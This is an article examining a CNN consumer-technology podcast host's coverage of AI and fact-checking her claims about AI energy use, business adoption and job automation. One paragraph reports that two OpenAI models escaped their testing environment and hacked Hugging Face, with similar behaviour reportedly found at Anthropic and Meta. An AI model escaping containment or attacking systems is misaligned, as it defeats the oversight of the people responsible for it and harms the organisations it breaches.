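By May 12, 2026, Duffy had made 74 original episodes, not counting the trailer, two repeats, and two episodes shared with other CNN podcasts. The table counts each episode once, by its main subject.

| Main subject | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 28 | Voice-cloning scams, AI in hiring, AI-generated music |
| Privacy, security and scams | 13 | Passwords, doorbell cameras, face scans at airports |
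| Social media, screens and children | 13 | The TikTok ban, smartphones for teenagers, fact-checking |
| Devices, apps and transport | 12 | Smart glasses, sports betting, self-driving cars |
| Health and genetics | 5 | Fitness trackers, longevity treatments |
| Personal finance | 2 | Tariffs, preparing for a recession |
| The podcast itself | 1 | Its first anniversary |

Some of these choices are debatable. Smart glasses and face scans also use AI, so a looser definition would raise the AI count well above 28.

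AI's share of the podcast has stayed fairly steady, while its share of Duffy's written work has grown. AI was the main subject of 8 of the 22 episodes up to April 2025, 11 of the next 26, and 9 of the last 26. The podcast seems to have remained a general guide to consumer technology, as originally planned, while her news coverage changed with the industry.

Five of the 28 AI episodes are about fakes and scams, five are about using AI for companionship, romance or remembering the dead, and four are about the arts. Only one, in February 2026, was about whether AI could become smarter than people and threaten humanity. Duffy's guest, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, argued that the industry should not be trying to build such a system. Frosst is an expert, but he also competes with the companies that are trying to build one.

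Duffy returned to the dangers of advanced AI that August, after two OpenAI models escaped from their testing environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. CNN reported in the episode notes that Anthropic and Meta had discovered similar behaviour. Duffy asked Steven Adler, an AI researcher, whether people should be alarmed and whether they could do anything about it. In the notes, CNN also directed listeners to an earlier episode on password managers.

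### The police reports and the Front Page Awards

Duffy's most ambitious work for the podcast is a two-part report, released on August 5 and 12, 2025, about police officers who use AI to draft their reports. Such software typically turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft, which the officer then corrects. Prosecutors rely on police reports when they decide whether to bring charges, and a mistake that an officer misses could count against a defendant in court.

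For the first part, Duffy went to Fort Collins, Colorado, where officers had used the tool for about a year. She also interviewed an executive from the company that makes it. In the second part, she watched a demonstration and spoke to a legal advocate about the questions the tool raises for lawyers, judges and the public. Duffy and Emily Williams reported and wrote both parts, and Williams produced them. No other episode up to May 2026 has a similar reporting and writing credit.

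The Newswomen's Club of New York (2026) gave Duffy, Seidel and Williams its 2025 Front Page Award for audio feature reporting. The awards go to women journalists in the New York area, so the field is narrower than for a national prize, but it includes journalists from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the television networks.

It was at least Duffy's second Front Page Award. When CNN announced the podcast in 2024, it mentioned one for her reporting on Google's layoffs the year before. The Newswomen's Club of New York (2023) gave that award, for business reporting, jointly to Duffy and her colleague Catherine Thorbecke for a story about employees who had loved working at Google until it laid off thousands of people by email. CNN left out Thorbecke, as it had left out Kish when it mentioned the Portland prize. Duffy is not among the winners the Newswomen's Club of New York (2024)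 announced.

### Young people and chatbots

On January 13, 2026, six days after the court filing on Megan Garcia's settlement, Duffy released an episode on whether chatbots are safe for young people. Her guest was Julie Scelfo, founder of the nonprofit Mothers Against Media Addiction. According to CNN, Duffy asked what parents need to know and what they can do immediately to protect their children. The episode notes mentioned the families' lawsuits, the companies' new safety measures and the laws that legislators were starting to propose.

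Scelfo was well placed to advise worried parents, but she campaigns on the issue, and the notes list no researcher or chatbot company alongside her. A month earlier, the podcast featured Avi Schiffmann, the 23-year-old inventor of Friend, a necklace that listens to its wearer and chats through an app. He took a very different view, telling Duffy that people should embrace a new kind of relationship with AI. Neither guest could establish how often chatbots harm young people, because that would require research on many users.

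### What Duffy thinks about AI

Duffy described her views most fully in the December 2025 interview with Murphy Moo. She was warier there than in CNN's launch announcement, where she had called it "exciting" to see technology expand what people can do.

Duffy objected to Silicon Valley presenting the future of AI as more or less inevitable. She said individuals have "a lot more control" over it than the industry may want them to realise, because they can choose how they use it. She made the same argument at a University of Portland conference on AI and Catholic education in 2026, but also mentioned what voters ask of elected officials and how communities build data centres. The later version is more convincing because one person who stops using a chatbot has almost no effect on the company, whereas Character.AI restricted teenagers' use after lawsuits, news reports and questions from regulators.

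Her main ethical concern in the interview was privacy. Social-media companies infer what people are like from what they watch and click on, but people tell chatbots about themselves directly. Duffy wanted to know how much of this information chatbot companies keep, who can see it, and whether they use it to sell things or to hold people's attention for longer than is healthy. In June 2026 she made an episode about the risk that chatbot conversations could be used as evidence in court.

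On relationships, Duffy said that AI works best as a supplement to other people rather than a replacement. She based this partly on two guests from early 2025. Grace Clarke, a marketing professional, used ChatGPT to think through her dates late in the evening, when no therapist would be available, but still relied on her friends. Rebecca Nolan, an audio producer, made a chatbot based on her dead father. It generated false memories of their time together, and Nolan felt these interfered with her real ones.

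Both cases fit Duffy's rule, but they differ in how accurate the AI had to be as well as in whether it replaced a person. Clarke wanted a quick sounding board and could tolerate an occasional mistake, while Nolan needed the chatbot to be right about her father. A later episode complicates the rule a little. Lucy Simic, who had stage 4 cancer, helped build a chatbot from her own thoughts and memories as a kind of memoir. Unlike Nolan's father, she could correct the chatbot herself.

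Duffy also warned that companies program chatbots to be agreeable, whereas friends sometimes offer criticism that people need to hear. She noted that some companies were experimenting with regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

In December 2025, Duffy said nobody knew yet whether AI needs new laws or whether existing ones can deal with the harm, and that lawsuits over safety and copyright would start to provide an answer. Garcia's case, one of the best-known over safety, was settled the following month, so it would provide less of an answer than it might have. Duffy praised the Take It Down Act as an example of Democrats and Republicans acting together against a real harm.

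Duffy experiments with AI because she covers it, but she rarely uses it for research. She doesn't use it to write at work because she doesn't trust it to be accurate. She also thinks a messy first draft is part of how a writer works out ideas, so a better chatbot might not change her mind. She likes using AI to translate signs and menus when she travels, and she was hopeful about its use in finding new drugs.

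### Does AI search use 30 times as much energy?

Duffy told Murphy Moo that the environmental impact was one reason she used AI sparingly. She cited an estimate that an AI web search takes 30 times as much energy as a traditional one. The estimate came from Sasha Luccioni, who led work on climate and AI at Hugging Face and had been a guest in February 2025.

Companies had published much lower figures for AI by the time of the interview. Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain how OpenAI had measured it. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025), a paper by Google employees, explains its method and reports that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's chatbot, used 0.24 watt-hours. Google said in 2009 that an ordinary search used about 0.3 watt-hours,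 which would make a search and a chatbot prompt roughly equal in energy use.

Ordinary search has probably become more efficient since 2009. But for Luccioni's ratio to hold for the median Gemini prompt, a search would have to use only 0.008 watt-hours, about one thirty-eighth of Google's 2009 figure. Elsworth and colleagues also reported that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so a prompt would have used about 8 watt-hours at the start of that year, or 26 times the 2009 figure for a search. Luccioni's ratio may have been reasonable for older systems and out of date when Duffy repeated it.

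Google's figure is for a median text prompt and excludes the energy used to train the model. An AI search that reads many web pages may use more. AI's total demand for electricity can also keep growing even as each prompt uses less. Duffy's concern about data centres is therefore better founded than her habit of asking whether a single question to ChatGPT is "worth it".

### Did 95% of organisations get nothing from AI?

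In the same interview, Duffy said a recent MIT study had found that 95% of organisations that had piloted AI systems saw no benefit to their bottom line. The study was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. The businesses were not a random sample, and the researchers looked for measurable effects within months, which is a demanding test for a new tool.

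Duffy fairly repeated the 95% failure rate that Challapally and colleagues described, but their figures support a milder claim. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised AI tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot put the tool into full use.

Newer evidence supports this. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, found that 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit. Companies may overstate the effect in a survey, but 37% is far more than 5%. Most companies still reported no effect, which fits Duffy's broader point that most organisations were still working out where to use AI.

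### Is a whole job hard to automate?

At the 2026 conference, Duffy and Natalie Nelson-Marsh, who teaches communication at the University of Portland, spoke about work. Duffy said that many companies blame AI for layoffs that also have other causes, such as a difficult economy or too much hiring during the pandemic. In her view, AI takes over tasks, and a company may then need fewer people. She said a whole job is "very difficult" to automate because every job involves talking to people and building relationships. Her position was more careful than a heading in the University of Portland's *Will AI Take Your Job?*, which says that AI isn't taking jobs.

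Her best example was Airbnb's chief technology officer, who was using eight to ten AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for work that employees would once have done. He told her this was more overwhelming because the agents worked around the clock and came back to him at random times. The story supports her view that people still have to direct the work. It is less reassuring about jobs, since one manager was supervising work that might otherwise have gone to a whole team.

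The Remote Labor Index is a harder test of her claim. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had reached 41.3%.

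A project is larger than a task but smaller than most jobs, and the index does not test whether an agent can win over a client or manage colleagues. The best model also still failed at most of the projects. But many freelancers make their living from projects like these, so for them losing tasks may be little different from losing a job. Duffy's claim is more likely to hold for a nurse or a sales manager than for a freelance designer, and it has become less likely to hold for the designer since she made it.

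Layoff figures can't settle the matter. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count relies on the companies' explanations, which Duffy told the conference to doubt. It also leaves out cases where a company used AI instead of hiring someone.
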